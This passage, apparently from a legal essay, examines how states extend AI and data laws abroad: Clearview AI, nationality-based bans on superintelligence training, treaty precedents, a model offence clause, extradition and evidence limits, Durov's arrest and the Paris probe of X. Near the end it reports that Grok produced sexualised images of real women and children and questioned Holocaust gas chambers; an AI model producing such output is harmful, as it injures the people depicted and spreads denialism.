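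The Austrian privacy group noyb instead filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers on 28 October 2025. It relied on section 63 of Austria's data protection act, which makes some deliberate misuse of personal data a crime. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) notes that executives could face jail; the maximum sentence is one year. PPC Land's headline, *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*, overstates the case's progress, because a complaint only asks prosecutors to investigate. No charges appear to have followed.

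A prosecution would put a different kind of pressure on Clearview. The company never has to enter Austria, but its managers may want to attend a conference in Vienna or change planes there. China had similar leverage over the founders of Manus once they were in Beijing.

### What a market can do

Companies that want European customers behave differently. In September 2026 the Irish regulator fined Google €403 million over location data and gave it six months to bring its processing into compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ireland’s data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data*). Google can challenge such a fine in court but can hardly ignore it, because it has its European headquarters in Dublin and earns a great deal from European advertisers.

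Jurisdiction based on market access also avoids two weaknesses of jurisdiction based on nationality, because a company cannot escape the rules by reincorporating abroad and its foreign rivals have to follow them too.

Protection by location and market works best for states with markets that companies need. *Jurisdiction Unbound* (Krisch, 2022) argues that thin territorial links now let a few large economies govern business worldwide, while people in weaker states have little say in the rules. This criticism is fair, because if Uruguay copied the AI Act, a developer that disliked the result might leave. Nationality-based jurisdiction is in principle equally open to every state, although a small state may have few developers to regulate.

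The other limit is enforcement abroad. Clearview collected photos from Europe but sold nothing there, so Europe had no sales to block. Someone who publishes a model's weights for free from another continent may be in much the same position. The GDPR's monitoring test gives regulators jurisdiction to prescribe in Clearview's case, but their jurisdiction to enforce stops at their borders, and American courts have little reason to collect a foreign regulator's fine.

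The AI Act may protect them even less. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that build facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of the internet, which is almost exactly what Clearview's product does. But when police in Texas search the database on an American server, nobody has sold a system or is using its output in the Union, so Article 2 does not obviously apply.

European regulators could still use market rules to keep Clearview's service out of Europe. In 2021 Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police for using it, and the company now has no known customers in the EU. But the regulators could not get Europeans removed from Clearview's database.

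Illinois had more success. Its biometric privacy law requires companies to get consent before they collect faceprints and lets people sue for damages. After settling a lawsuit there in May 2022, Clearview blocked searches of photos located in Illinois and stopped making faceprints from images whose data pointed to the state. The company evidently could filter faces by location when a local court had power over it. But the filter must have missed many Illinois faces, because only about 2% of the images carried location data.

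Even in the United States, people in Clearview's database have had trouble getting compensation. In July 2026, a federal appeals court threw out a separate nationwide settlement (Bilyk, 2026, *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn't represent everyone involved, judges say*). The judges called the benefits it offered class members across the country "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

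### Adding nationality

A passive personality rule in the GDPR would protect the Portuguese woman in São Paulo from her Brazilian chatbot. It would not have made Clearview pay its fines, because European regulators already had a legal basis for imposing them. The rule could also make privacy worse. Clearview can't tell people's nationality from their faces, so to comply with a rule about EU citizens it would have to find out the nationality of everyone in its database, collecting more of the information the GDPR is supposed to limit. If nationality replaced location instead of supplementing it, the Brazilian tourist in Paris would lose his protection.

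Active personality would add more to the AI Act. The EU could forbid its citizens from building a scraped face database anywhere, even for customers in Texas. This would cover a Belgian engineer in California whose work the Act does not now cover. But her American colleagues could lawfully finish the database, and employers might stop hiring Europeans for work that comes close to what is banned. Such a rule makes more sense for the Act's short list of banned practices than for its extensive paperwork requirements.

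Article 42 already gives China a limited basis for passive personality jurisdiction. Extending the whole law to citizens abroad would help the student in Paris if a French company misused her data and France did nothing. But it would also give Chinese officials a reason to demand information from foreign services about their Chinese users, some of whom may have left China to get away from those officials.

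The American rule has the opposite gap. It binds American sellers, but a French broker who already holds Americans' genetic data can generally sell it to a Chinese buyer. The Justice Department partly closes this gap by requiring US persons who sell such data to other foreigners to include a contract term forbidding resale to the listed countries. Congress could extend the rule to anyone in the world who holds data about Americans, but a hospital in Lyon would then have to record which of its patients were American before it let a Chinese supplier maintain its computers.

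## Bans that bind researchers and companies wherever they work

A rule that stopped a Belgian engineer from building a face database in California would affect one kind of product. Some legislators and campaigners want a much broader ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. If only some countries adopt such a ban, developers may move to the others. Active personality looks like an obvious answer, because a country's ban could still apply to its nationals after they move.

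### The safe-haven argument

Suppose B bans the training of dangerous models and C does not. The case for applying B's ban to its nationals in C runs as follows:

1. If B bans dangerous development only on its own territory, the work can move to a state that allows it.
2. The people and companies best able to do the work are nationals of B, or of other states willing to ban it.
3. Those states may lawfully forbid their nationals to do it anywhere.
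4. Enough of those nationals would obey to hold back the work abroad.
5. So a ban that follows nationals would prevent some dangerous development that a territorial ban would only relocate.

Companies can relocate their people, as Manus did when it moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore within months. Chips are harder to move. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. They point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that one Dutch company makes the machines TSMC needs. A haven would be of little use to developers without chips, so chip controls might work regardless of anyone's nationality.

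Chip controls may not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years. The people who know the methods would then matter more relative to the chips.

A ban would need to reach only a small group of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think the group critical to the most advanced models probably numbers in the hundreds. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Where someone studied is only a rough guide to citizenship, but an American ban on citizens would clearly miss many of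 the people it was meant for. A ban on residents would stop applying to them once they moved away.

A laboratory that employed only a few nationals of the banning state could also replace those who obeyed with other researchers. This objection is weaker against a ban on companies, because a leading developer brings money, chips, staff and unpublished know-how, and a permissive state could not easily find all of these elsewhere.

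Foreign rivals are a bigger problem than replacements. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years. Neither competitor would be an American company operating in secret. American active personality jurisdiction would not cover a Chinese laboratory staffed by Chinese citizens.

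International law almost never prevents a state from binding its own researchers and companies when they work abroad. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI, even though nobody knows how likely it is. If that is right, the duty still would not necessarily require a state to apply its rules to citizens working in other countries.

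Constitutions may limit such bans. An American ban on sharing research would raise free speech questions that the courts have never settled, even for nuclear weapons. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on training models would be legally safer than a ban on discussing how to train them.

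A researcher could also escape the ban by giving up her citizenship before she started. B could make that harder by treating an agreement to join a banned project as an offence, since she might then break the law while still a citizen.

The evidence from export controls is mixed on whether people would obey such a ban. Companies, which had reputations and American business to protect, quickly pulled American staff off work in China after the 2022 chip rule. But the three Americans who hacked for the Emirates, whose government wanted secrecy, ignored repeated warnings. A ban would probably stop well-known companies and their employees from taking banned work abroad, but would do less to stop a specialist whom a government had recruited in secret.

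Scher and colleagues accept that a small team using ordinary computers could be hard to detect. To detect larger projects, they rely partly on whistleblowers, and members of their agreement would offer these people asylum. A nationality-based offence could help by giving B's citizens inside a project a personal reason to report it, provided B promised not to prosecute them. States could also pay people to stay away from such projects. From 1994 an international centre funded peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists, so that they had less reason to sell their skills.

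The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that a ban on nationals could stop B's own companies, and most of the researchers they employ, from escaping B's law by moving. The ban could not stop a rival that never depended on B's nationals.

### The chemical weapons clause

The best precedent for such a ban is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993. It bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons, or helping anyone else do so. Under Article VII(1)(a), each member must make these acts crimes on its own territory. Article VII(1)(c) requires it to extend those criminal laws to prohibited acts "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality".

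This makes active personality jurisdiction compulsory. A French chemist who makes nerve gas in a country outside the treaty must be liable under French law, even if local law allows it. "Natural persons" means human beings, so the clause does not require members to pursue their companies abroad, though some do. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 applies abroad to companies incorporated in the United Kingdom as well as to British nationals, and the maximum sentence for an individual is life in prison. A prosecution in England needs the Attorney General's consent.

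Almost every state has joined the convention, which removes most of the usual objections to active personality. A company cannot object that the ban puts it at a disadvantage, because almost all its foreign rivals are also barred from selling nerve gas. Dual criminality is seldom an obstacle either, because the other country should have the same offence. The nationality clause matters mainly for conduct in the few countries outside the convention, and in member states that have not passed the laws they promised or cannot enforce them.

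Such a clause might be needed to reach someone like Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman who in the 1980s sold Iraq large quantities of a chemical it used to make mustard gas. He lived in Baghdad from 1989 until the 2003 invasion, then returned to the Netherlands. Dutch courts convicted him of complicity in war crimes, and his final sentence was more than sixteen years. Because the sales came before the convention, prosecutors used Dutch war crimes law, which also applied to what Dutch citizens did abroad.

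An AI treaty could easily copy the clause, but not the definition of what is banned. Under the convention, whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon depends largely on its intended purpose. That test works for a chemist filling shells but not for a company training a very capable model, because the company will sincerely say that it wants to cure diseases and sell software. An AI ban needs a different test, such as a limit on the amount of computation used, and states have to agree on it before they ask one another to punish people for violating it.

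### The German stem-cell law

Germany made it a crime to do some stem cell research that other countries allowed. Its Stem Cell Act of 2002 banned the import and use of human embryonic stem cells because obtaining them destroys an embryo. Researchers could get a permit only for cells obtained before 1 January 2002, and anyone who worked without one faced up to three years in prison. Other countries, including Britain, licensed research on newer cells.

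The Act did not mention work abroad, but Germany's general criminal code created two risks for researchers. First, it applied to public officials who acted abroad in connection with their duties, and many German professors are public officials. A professor who used newer cells during a research stay in Edinburgh might therefore have committed a crime. Second, it could punish someone in Germany for helping with an act abroad, even if the act was legal there, so a colleague in Munich who sent the Edinburgh team advice might also have been at risk. Both risked prison over an experiment that British law allowed, though the colleague's case rests on territory because he acted in Germany.

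Lawyers disagreed about how great the risk was, and no scientist is known to have gone to prison, but the uncertainty itself did damage. In 2006 the German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of research, warned that the law was isolating German scientists from international projects and called for an end to the threat of prosecution.

Parliament changed the law in 2008, by 346 votes to 228. It moved the cut-off date to 1 May 2007 and limited the rules on use to cells in Germany. A German professor could now work with newer cells in Edinburgh, and her colleague could advise her. Parliament kept the moral rule for laboratories in Germany but stopped applying it to experiments that other democracies permitted.

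The episode is a warning for AI, but not a decisive one. The German law was meant partly to keep German research free of something many Germans thought wrong, which it could do even if the experiments continued elsewhere. A ban on dangerous AI, by contrast, fails if the same model appears in C a few months later without B's researchers. But a sufficiently dangerous model in C could endanger people in B, whereas a stem-cell experiment in Edinburgh did not endanger anyone in Munich, so B has a better reason than Germany had to apply its ban to its researchers abroad. B should still state plainly where the offence applies, as Germany's 2008 reform did.

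### Twenty years of bribery law alone

The United States tried a unilateral ban on a much larger scale. In the mid-1970s, more than 400 American companies admitted to questionable or illegal payments, many of them to foreign officials. Congress responded in 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. The act covered American citizens and companies, and foreign companies with securities registered in the United States, but it left most foreign competitors free to pay bribes. German companies could deduct foreign bribes from their taxes until the late 1990s.

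The original Foreign Corrupt Practices Act required more than nationality for jurisdiction. Prosecutors also had to show that the defendant had used the mail, the telephone or some other means of interstate commerce. In 1998, Congress dropped that requirement for Americans and American companies acting abroad.

American companies complained that honest bidders were losing contracts to rivals who bribed. The evidence that the Act hurt them is mixed. In 1995, the economist James Hines found unusual declines in American investment and aircraft sales in countries where bribery was common, and concluded that the Act had weakened American companies without doing much to reduce bribery. The economist Shang-Jin Wei found that American investors avoided corrupt countries, but not noticeably more than investors from other rich countries did. If the Act had been a heavy burden, the difference would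 probably have been larger.

In 1988, Congress asked the president to seek an anti-bribery agreement with other rich countries. Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and several other states signed the resulting convention in December 1997. Under Article 4, a state that can prosecute its nationals for crimes committed abroad must be able to do so for foreign bribery, "according to the same principles". This clause is weaker than the chemical weapons clause because it lets a state that normally requires dual criminality keep that requirement.

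More than forty states now belong to the convention, but China and India do not. Researchers who studied foreign companies in Vietnam found evidence that companies from non-member states bribed more after the convention's members came under closer scrutiny. Replacement can therefore happen even after many states have joined, if important competitors have not.

In February 2025, President Donald Trump repeated the old complaint that excessive enforcement harmed American companies, and ordered the Justice Department to pause new foreign-bribery investigations for up to 180 days. New guidelines in June let cases resume, but prosecutors were to concentrate on bribery that involved criminal cartels, threatened national security or deprived identifiable American companies of business. A senior official also had to approve each new investigation. The administration made these changes without Congress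 amending the Act.

The complaint was somewhat out of date, since foreign companies had paid most of the largest penalties. But the pause shows how easily a government can stop enforcing a law that its own companies dislike. An AI ban that bound only B's nationals would face the same pressure from the start, probably from companies with far more money at stake. The convention offers some protection, because other members can keep enforcing their laws when one stops. A month after the American pause, Britain, France and Switzerland announced a joint anti-corruption task force.

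### What the proposed AI bans cover

Current proposals mostly do not apply to nationals abroad. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to outlaw superintelligence in the United States. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people who break the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The summary contains no clause on Americans abroad. It proposes dealing with other countries through international agreements, work with allies, and export controls.

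The summary applies the ban to every "person or entity". That probably would not include an American in Singapore unless the bill itself is more explicit, because American statutes normally apply only within the United States.

In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill the same month, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills rarely become law. The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, rejects active personality. Under section 38, nobody commits an offence "solely by reason of activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom". A Briton could therefore not be guilty for joining a banned project in California, though a foreigner there who directs one in London could be. ControlAI describes a national ban as a first step towards an international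 agreement, which the draft would oblige the government to seek.

MIRI's draft treaty is much more ambitious, and it borrows several provisions from the Chemical Weapons Convention. But its articles banning large training runs and restricted research have no equivalent of Article VII(1)(c). Members must stop "any entity within" their jurisdiction from doing banned work, and must set penalties for "domestic researchers and organizations". A member could argue that its citizens abroad are within its jurisdiction because it can make law for them. That reading is too uncertain to justify imprisoning anyone, so the drafters would do better to borrow the chemical weapons clause as well.

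The omission matters most for countries outside the agreement. In their notes, Scher and colleagues consider a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and they make each member responsible for the activity in its own territory. This does not cover a member's citizen who moves to a non-member country and works for a company there. The draft would allow members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb a non-member's dangerous AI project. It would be odd to authorise this before making it a crime for members' own citizens to work on such a project.

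Scher and colleagues also suggest that states might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of ASI, at humanity's expense, as a crime against humanity. This would provide another basis for active personality jurisdiction, because the International Criminal Court can try nationals of its member states for such crimes wherever they commit them. It can also try anyone who commits them on a member's territory. But the United States and China are not members.

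One American bill would restrict nationals even when they work abroad. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Josh Hawley introduced that January, would forbid US persons to intentionally carry out AI research or development in China, or for Chinese companies and universities anywhere. The definition of a US person covers individuals "wherever located or employed", and companies that US persons control. Fines could reach $1 million for an individual and $100 million for a company. A convicted permanent resident, unlike a citizen, could also face deportation.

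Hawley's bill would apply to Americans abroad, as a law against AI safe havens should, but it is meant to keep American skills away from China rather than to make AI safer. Its definition of AI is so wide that an American doctor in Hong Kong could break the law by helping a local hospital develop software to read X-rays. Yet an American who helped build a superintelligence for a Singaporean company in Singapore would not break it, provided no Chinese institution was involved.

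A state could also regulate foreign developers based on the danger they pose rather than their nationality. The Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* proposes covering companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. This would let Britain act before the harm occurred and would treat all foreign companies alike. But it extends effects jurisdiction from actual to possible effects, which other states may not accept. The paper also warns Britain against overreaching abroad. Active personality jurisdiction covers fewer developers but has a firmer legal basis.

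### A model clause

If B wanted its ban to follow its nationals, it could add a clause like this:

1. It is an offence to train an AI model in breach of a limit that the regulator has published, or to make a substantial technical contribution to that training.
2. The offender must know the facts that put the training over the limit, or be aware of a substantial risk that it is over the limit and go ahead without good reason.
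3. Outside B, the offence applies to (a) citizens of B who have lived there for at least five years as adults, (b) foreigners who habitually live in B, and (c) companies incorporated in B or managed from B.
4. It is no defence that the training was lawful where it took place, unless that state supervised it under safety rules that B has recognised as equivalent.
5. The head of the prosecution service must approve any prosecution for conduct abroad, and must report to parliament each year on the cases refused.

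In the original worked case, B's citizen, the engineer, modifies a published model in C so that it gives medical advice. Suppose B adopts the limits in MIRI's draft, which count the arithmetic operations used in training. The draft allows up to 10<sup>24</sup> operations for training a new model and up to 10<sup>23</sup> for further training of an existing one. Runs below 10<sup>22</sup> need no approval. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations by multiplying the model's parameters by the number of training tokens (words or parts of words), and then by six. If the engineer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens, she uses 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion operations, or about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup>, which is less than a twentieth of the 10<sup>22</sup> at which monitoring begins.

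She is therefore not guilty, even though her system badly hurt a patient. That is the right result, since this clause deals with models that are too dangerous to create, and careless testing needs a separate law. The clinic in D is not guilty either, because it only used the system.

The company in A may face a greater legal risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI published in 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, five times their limit. If A had the same clause and its company trained a new model with that many operations, the company would commit an offence even if it rented the computers in C. Reincorporating in G would not change this while its managers stayed in A.

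**A job at a banned project.** Suppose the engineer joins a laboratory in C that is training a model over the limit with C's permission. The clause binds her because she grew up in B and worked there until she was thirty. Someone who left B as a baby could take the job. The five-year test reflects di Martino's argument that a person's tie to a country matters more than their citizenship, and nobody can escape it by waiting abroad for a few years.

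A dual criminality requirement would protect her, but the clause omits it because the work is legal in a haven. A ban that depended on local law would fail in the only countries where B needed it. This is harsh on someone who obeys the law of the country she lives in. The exception for equivalent safety rules softens this by letting her work in any country that regulates the danger differently but to an equivalent standard. If C joined a treaty modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the problem would largely disappear, because the work would be a crime in C as well.

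The outcome may then depend on what she knew. The laboratory's managers know how many chips the run uses and for how long, but they may have told her it was a tenth of its real size. Under ControlAI's draft, a person can be reckless if she "failed to give due consideration" to a substantial risk that a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have weighed. That standard is appropriate for the people in charge, but the model clause's test, whether she was actually aware of the risk, is fairer to a junior employee from whom the company has withheld information. It would not protect her if she saw the electricity bills and decided not to ask about the size of the run.

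Prosecutors should usually focus on the project's leaders rather than its junior staff, especially junior staff willing to give evidence. The clause gives that decision to a prosecutor instead of a minister because in 2025 the US president ordered a pause in enforcement of the country's foreign bribery law. A government could still pressure the prosecutor, but parliament would at least see how many cases had not led to a prosecution.

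The limit is the hardest part to get right. If training methods keep improving threefold each year, after two years a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could produce a model that would once have needed nine times as many. The regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, and B's citizens abroad would have to keep up with the rules of a country they had left. B should therefore give them several months' notice of each change, so that a training run that was legal when it began does not become a crime before it ends.

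## Why enforcement stops at the border

A clause like B's gives prosecutors a law they can apply abroad. They still need a defendant, evidence and a way to collect the penalty, and if these are in another country, they usually need that country's help.

Suppose the engineer in the worked case knew that her medical system recommended dangerous doses and released it anyway. Her own state (B) and the injured patient's state (E) have both made this a crime and extended the law to acts committed abroad. B can rely on active personality and E on passive personality, but she lives in C, and neither state may arrest her there.

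### Finding her and getting the records

E's police have the patient's phone, which shows the clinic's answer but not who built the system. The engineer published the system under a username. A hosting company in A has her account details, and the clinic in D has the logs. The best evidence of what she knew is her test results, which are on her computer in C.

The court needs to know which version of the model gave the answer and under what instructions, because the same system can answer the same question differently the next day. If the clinic has since replaced that version, it may be impossible to repeat the test.

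The usual way to get such records is mutual legal assistance, in which one state gathers evidence for another. E's prosecutor writes a request, and E's justice ministry sends it to D's. Officials there check it against the treaty and D's law, a local prosecutor asks a court for an order, and the police serve the order on the clinic. The records then go back the same way. D can usually refuse a request if the case is political or if helping would harm D's essential interests, as it can under the UN Cybercrime Convention.

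Getting evidence from another country is slow. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Barack Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer a request. A year later, a Council of Europe committee concluded that six to 24 months was normal. A company may delete its logs within weeks. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime therefore lets a state ask another to have data preserved for at least 60 days while it prepares a full request, but this helps only if the police already know whose data to preserve.

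States therefore increasingly send orders straight to companies. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, providers subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data they control even if the server is abroad. An EU regulation that applies from 18 August 2026 gives many online services ten days to answer an order from another member state, or eight hours in an emergency. It covers services that let users communicate or store data, but whether a medical chatbot qualifies is debatable. Ryngaert thinks police may also be allowed to log in to a foreign network from their own country if they obtained the password lawfully, but that hacking into it is probably illegal.

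An agreement under the CLOUD Act lets British investigators send orders directly to American companies, but they can't use those orders to target US citizens or permanent residents, wherever they live. If the engineer were an American in France, a British investigator would have to use the slow route.

### Arrest and extradition

Once E has identified her, it can ask Interpol, the international police organisation, to circulate a red notice, a request to police worldwide to find a suspect and hold her for extradition. Each country decides what effect to give the notice, and the United States does not treat it as enough for an arrest.

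States have occasionally kidnapped suspects instead. The UN Security Council condemned Israel's seizure of Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960. In 1992 the US Supreme Court allowed the trial of a Mexican doctor whose abduction American agents had arranged, and the trial judge then acquitted him for lack of evidence. No government is likely to risk a similar dispute with another country over a harmful medical chatbot.

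That leaves extradition, the formal surrender of a suspect to another state for trial. States usually do this under treaties, which set several conditions.

The first obstacle to extradition is dual criminality. The conduct must normally be a crime in both states and punishable by at least a year in prison. In May 2000 the Love Bug, a worm that spread through emails headed "ILOVEYOU", infected millions of computers. Investigators traced it to Onel de Guzman, a computer student in Manila. The Philippines had no law against releasing such a program, so its prosecutors dropped the case and the United States could not extradite him. The Philippine parliament passed a law within weeks, but it came too late to apply to him.

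An AI ban would face the same problem. The model clause on dangerous training omits the dual criminality requirement so that it can apply to training in a safe haven, but B cannot remove that requirement from C's extradition law. If the training is legal in C, B can convict its citizen when she comes home, but it cannot make C extradite her.

Another, less well-known condition is a particular problem for passive personality. Under the European Convention on Extradition of 1957, a state may refuse a request about an offence committed outside the requesting state if its own law would not cover the same kind of offence committed abroad. C could therefore refuse E's request because C does not prosecute foreigners who carelessly or knowingly harm its citizens overseas. It could also refuse because the engineer did the work in C.

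Many extradition treaties also exclude political offences. This exception plainly covers treason, and courts have sometimes extended it to violence in an uprising, though newer treaties do not apply it to terrorism. It would not help the engineer, but it might help a researcher charged with illegal access to a computer after she exposed a government's surveillance system, because a court can consider why the government wants her extradited.

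Finally, many states will not surrender their own nationals. Brazil, China and Russia refuse, while Britain and the United States generally agree. Germany's constitution allows surrender only to other EU states and international courts, so a German engineer might be sent to France for trial but not to the United States. Inside the EU, a state also cannot insist on dual criminality for 32 listed kinds of offence, including computer crime, that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

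### Why the engineer's own state has the better chance

A treaty duty to extradite or prosecute does not guarantee a trial. Under the Budapest Convention, a member that refuses extradition because the suspect is its national must, if the requesting state asks, submit the case to its own prosecutors and report the result. Those prosecutors must seriously consider the case, but may decide that the evidence is too weak. Such a duty can still have some effect. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ordered Senegal to submit the torture case against Hissène Habré, Chad's former dictator, to its prosecutors or else extradite him. A special court in Dakar convicted him four years later.

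If the engineer flies home and B refuses to send her back to C, the active personality principle lets B try her itself with evidence from C. Ryngaert notes that the UN Convention against Corruption requires states to establish jurisdiction in this situation.

The compensation is only partial, because it depends on her going home. As long as she stays in C, B has to ask C to hand her over, as any other state would.

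E's position is usually worse, because the foreigners it wants to try tend to be in their own countries, which are most likely to protect them. If the engineer goes home to B, B will not extradite her, because it does not surrender its nationals. B may prosecute her itself, but under its own law and penalties. E can take custody of her only if she visits E or passes through a state willing to hand her over.

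That third state might also try her. Ryngaert describes a rule that lets Austria and the Netherlands prosecute a foreigner found on their territory if the act was also a crime where it happened and extradition is impossible for other reasons. Common-law countries such as England have no such rule.

### Trying someone who stays away

In July 2014 a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board, 196 of them Dutch. The Netherlands could claim jurisdiction over the killings of its own citizens (passive personality), and in 2017 Ukraine agreed to let it prosecute for the other victims too. In November 2022 a Dutch court sentenced two Russians and a Ukrainian to life in prison for murder and acquitted a third Russian. None of the convicted men attended the trial or has served any of the sentence, because Russia does not extradite its citizens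 and the Netherlands could not get custody of the Ukrainian either.

Dutch, French and Italian law allow trial in absentia, which means trial without the defendant present. An English court can proceed if the defendant knows about the trial and deliberately stays away, but American federal courts generally cannot start a trial without the defendant. The European Court of Human Rights requires a new trial for someone convicted in absentia who did not know of the case and had not given up the right to attend.

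Convicting an absent defendant still has some effect. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans, nearly all of them CIA officers, of kidnapping an Egyptian cleric in Milan. Six years later, Portuguese police arrested one of them, Sabrina de Sousa, as she travelled through Lisbon. She was close to being sent to an Italian prison when Italy's president reduced her sentence in 2017. A court can also confiscate property that an absent defendant has left in the country.

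Trial in absentia is especially weak in AI cases because a developer who stays away will probably also withhold her test results and training records. Prosecutors in the MH17 case had wreckage, intercepted calls and photographs of the missile launcher, whereas the judges in E might have only a screenshot and an expert's guess about why the system recommended that dose.

### Collecting the penalty

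If E convicts the engineer in her absence and fines her, but all her savings are in C, E cannot collect the fine just by sending the judgment to a court there. In 1825 Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another", and judges in most countries still follow that rule for fines and taxes.

Courts decline to collect foreign fines for much the same reason that police do not operate in other countries. A fine is an act of public power, so a court that collected one for another country would be using its own country's officers to carry out the other's policy. The court would also have to decide which foreign policies deserved its help, including those of governments that fine journalists. Judges would rather leave that choice to governments, which can make treaties.

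Courts are more willing to enforce foreign awards of compensation than foreign penalties. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court distinguished foreign laws that punish an offence against the public from those that give a private person a remedy. If a court in F awards the patient damages against the engineer, a court in C may well enforce the award, although some countries refuse to enforce the part meant to punish. A regulator's fine counts as punishment, which is why Clearview AI, in the United States, could ignore most of its European fines. For harm that has already happened, the patient's own lawsuit can therefore recover money abroad that a prosecutor could not collect through a fine.

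States do make exceptions. EU members collect one another's fines. After Italian courts sentenced the former footballer Robinho to nine years in prison for rape, Brazil would not extradite him, so in 2024 a Brazilian court ordered him to serve the sentence in Brazil. This gives the state where the crime happened most of what it wanted, but it requires two governments that trust each other's courts.

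### Pavel Durov at Le Bourget

French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed at Le Bourget airport near Paris on 24 August 2024. Four days later judges placed him under formal investigation, which in France means a suspect has been charged but may never be tried. The allegations included complicity in running a platform for illegal transactions, complicity in distributing child abuse images, and refusal to give investigators information. He had to post €5 million in bail, report to the police twice a week and stay in France.

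Durov was born in Russia and is a citizen of both France and the United Arab Emirates. France naturalised him in 2021 through a procedure for people who have made a special contribution to the country, according to Fortune's *Macron defends controversial decision to grant Telegram's founder citizenship in 2021* (2024). His French citizenship probably mattered less than The Insider suggests when it argues that this made it relatively straightforward to hold him accountable.

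France could apply its law on territorial grounds, without relying on active personality. Telegram had users in France and had ignored requests from French investigators. French law also treats an online offence against someone who lives in France as committed there, whatever the victim's nationality. These grounds would have covered a founder with only a Russian passport.

French police could arrest Durov because he was in France, not because he was a citizen. They can arrest a foreigner at Le Bourget as easily as a French national. Magistrates had reportedly issued warrants for Durov and his brother Nikolai that March, but these had little visible effect until Durov landed in France. If he had stayed in Dubai, his French citizenship would have given France an extra legal claim to him but no way to remove him from a country that also regards him as its citizen.

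His French nationality weakened other governments' attempts to help him. According to Al-Monitor (2024), Russia demanded consular access, and its foreign ministry complained that France treated French as his "main nationality". Fortune (2024) reported that the United Arab Emirates also asked for access. Under the 1930 Hague convention, a state may not give diplomatic protection to one of its nationals against another state whose nationality he also holds. France could therefore tell both governments that he was a French citizen.

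The arrest changed Telegram's behaviour before any trial. Within a month, the company said it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. *Decoding the message in the Telegram case*, from the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, describes the arrest as a unilateral step that followed from states' failure to agree on how to police such platforms.

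By July 2026, almost two years after Durov's arrest, the criminal case had not gone to trial. A judge lifted his travel ban in November 2025, but he attended a fourth round of questioning in Paris on 9 July 2026, which lasted more than six hours, according to Российская газета's *Французские следователи опять допросили Дурова* (2026). His lawyers said afterwards that investigators still had no evidence for the charges.

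### X, Grok and a letter from Washington

The same Paris cybercrime unit has been investigating Elon Musk's social network, X, since January 2025. The investigation began with claims that someone had manipulated X's algorithm. That November, it expanded to cover posts in which Grok, X's built-in chatbot, had questioned the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. Then, around the new year, Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children at users' request (Hendrix, 2026, *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*).

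On 3 February 2026, police searched X's Paris office. They needed no foreign government's permission because the office was in France. Prosecutors also summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. France had to ask the US government for help with anything in the United States, including people who would not attend.

The US Justice Department refused to help France investigate X. According to Reuters, the department said in a letter dated 17 April that France was using criminal law to regulate speech in a way contrary to the First Amendment. It also called the case an attempt at "wrongfully regulating through prosecution the business activities of a social media platform". Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026) reported that the rejected requests included attempts to compel interviews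 with Musk and other executives. The Paris prosecutor's office said it knew nothing of the letter and pointed to the independence of the French judiciary, according to CP24's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (2026).

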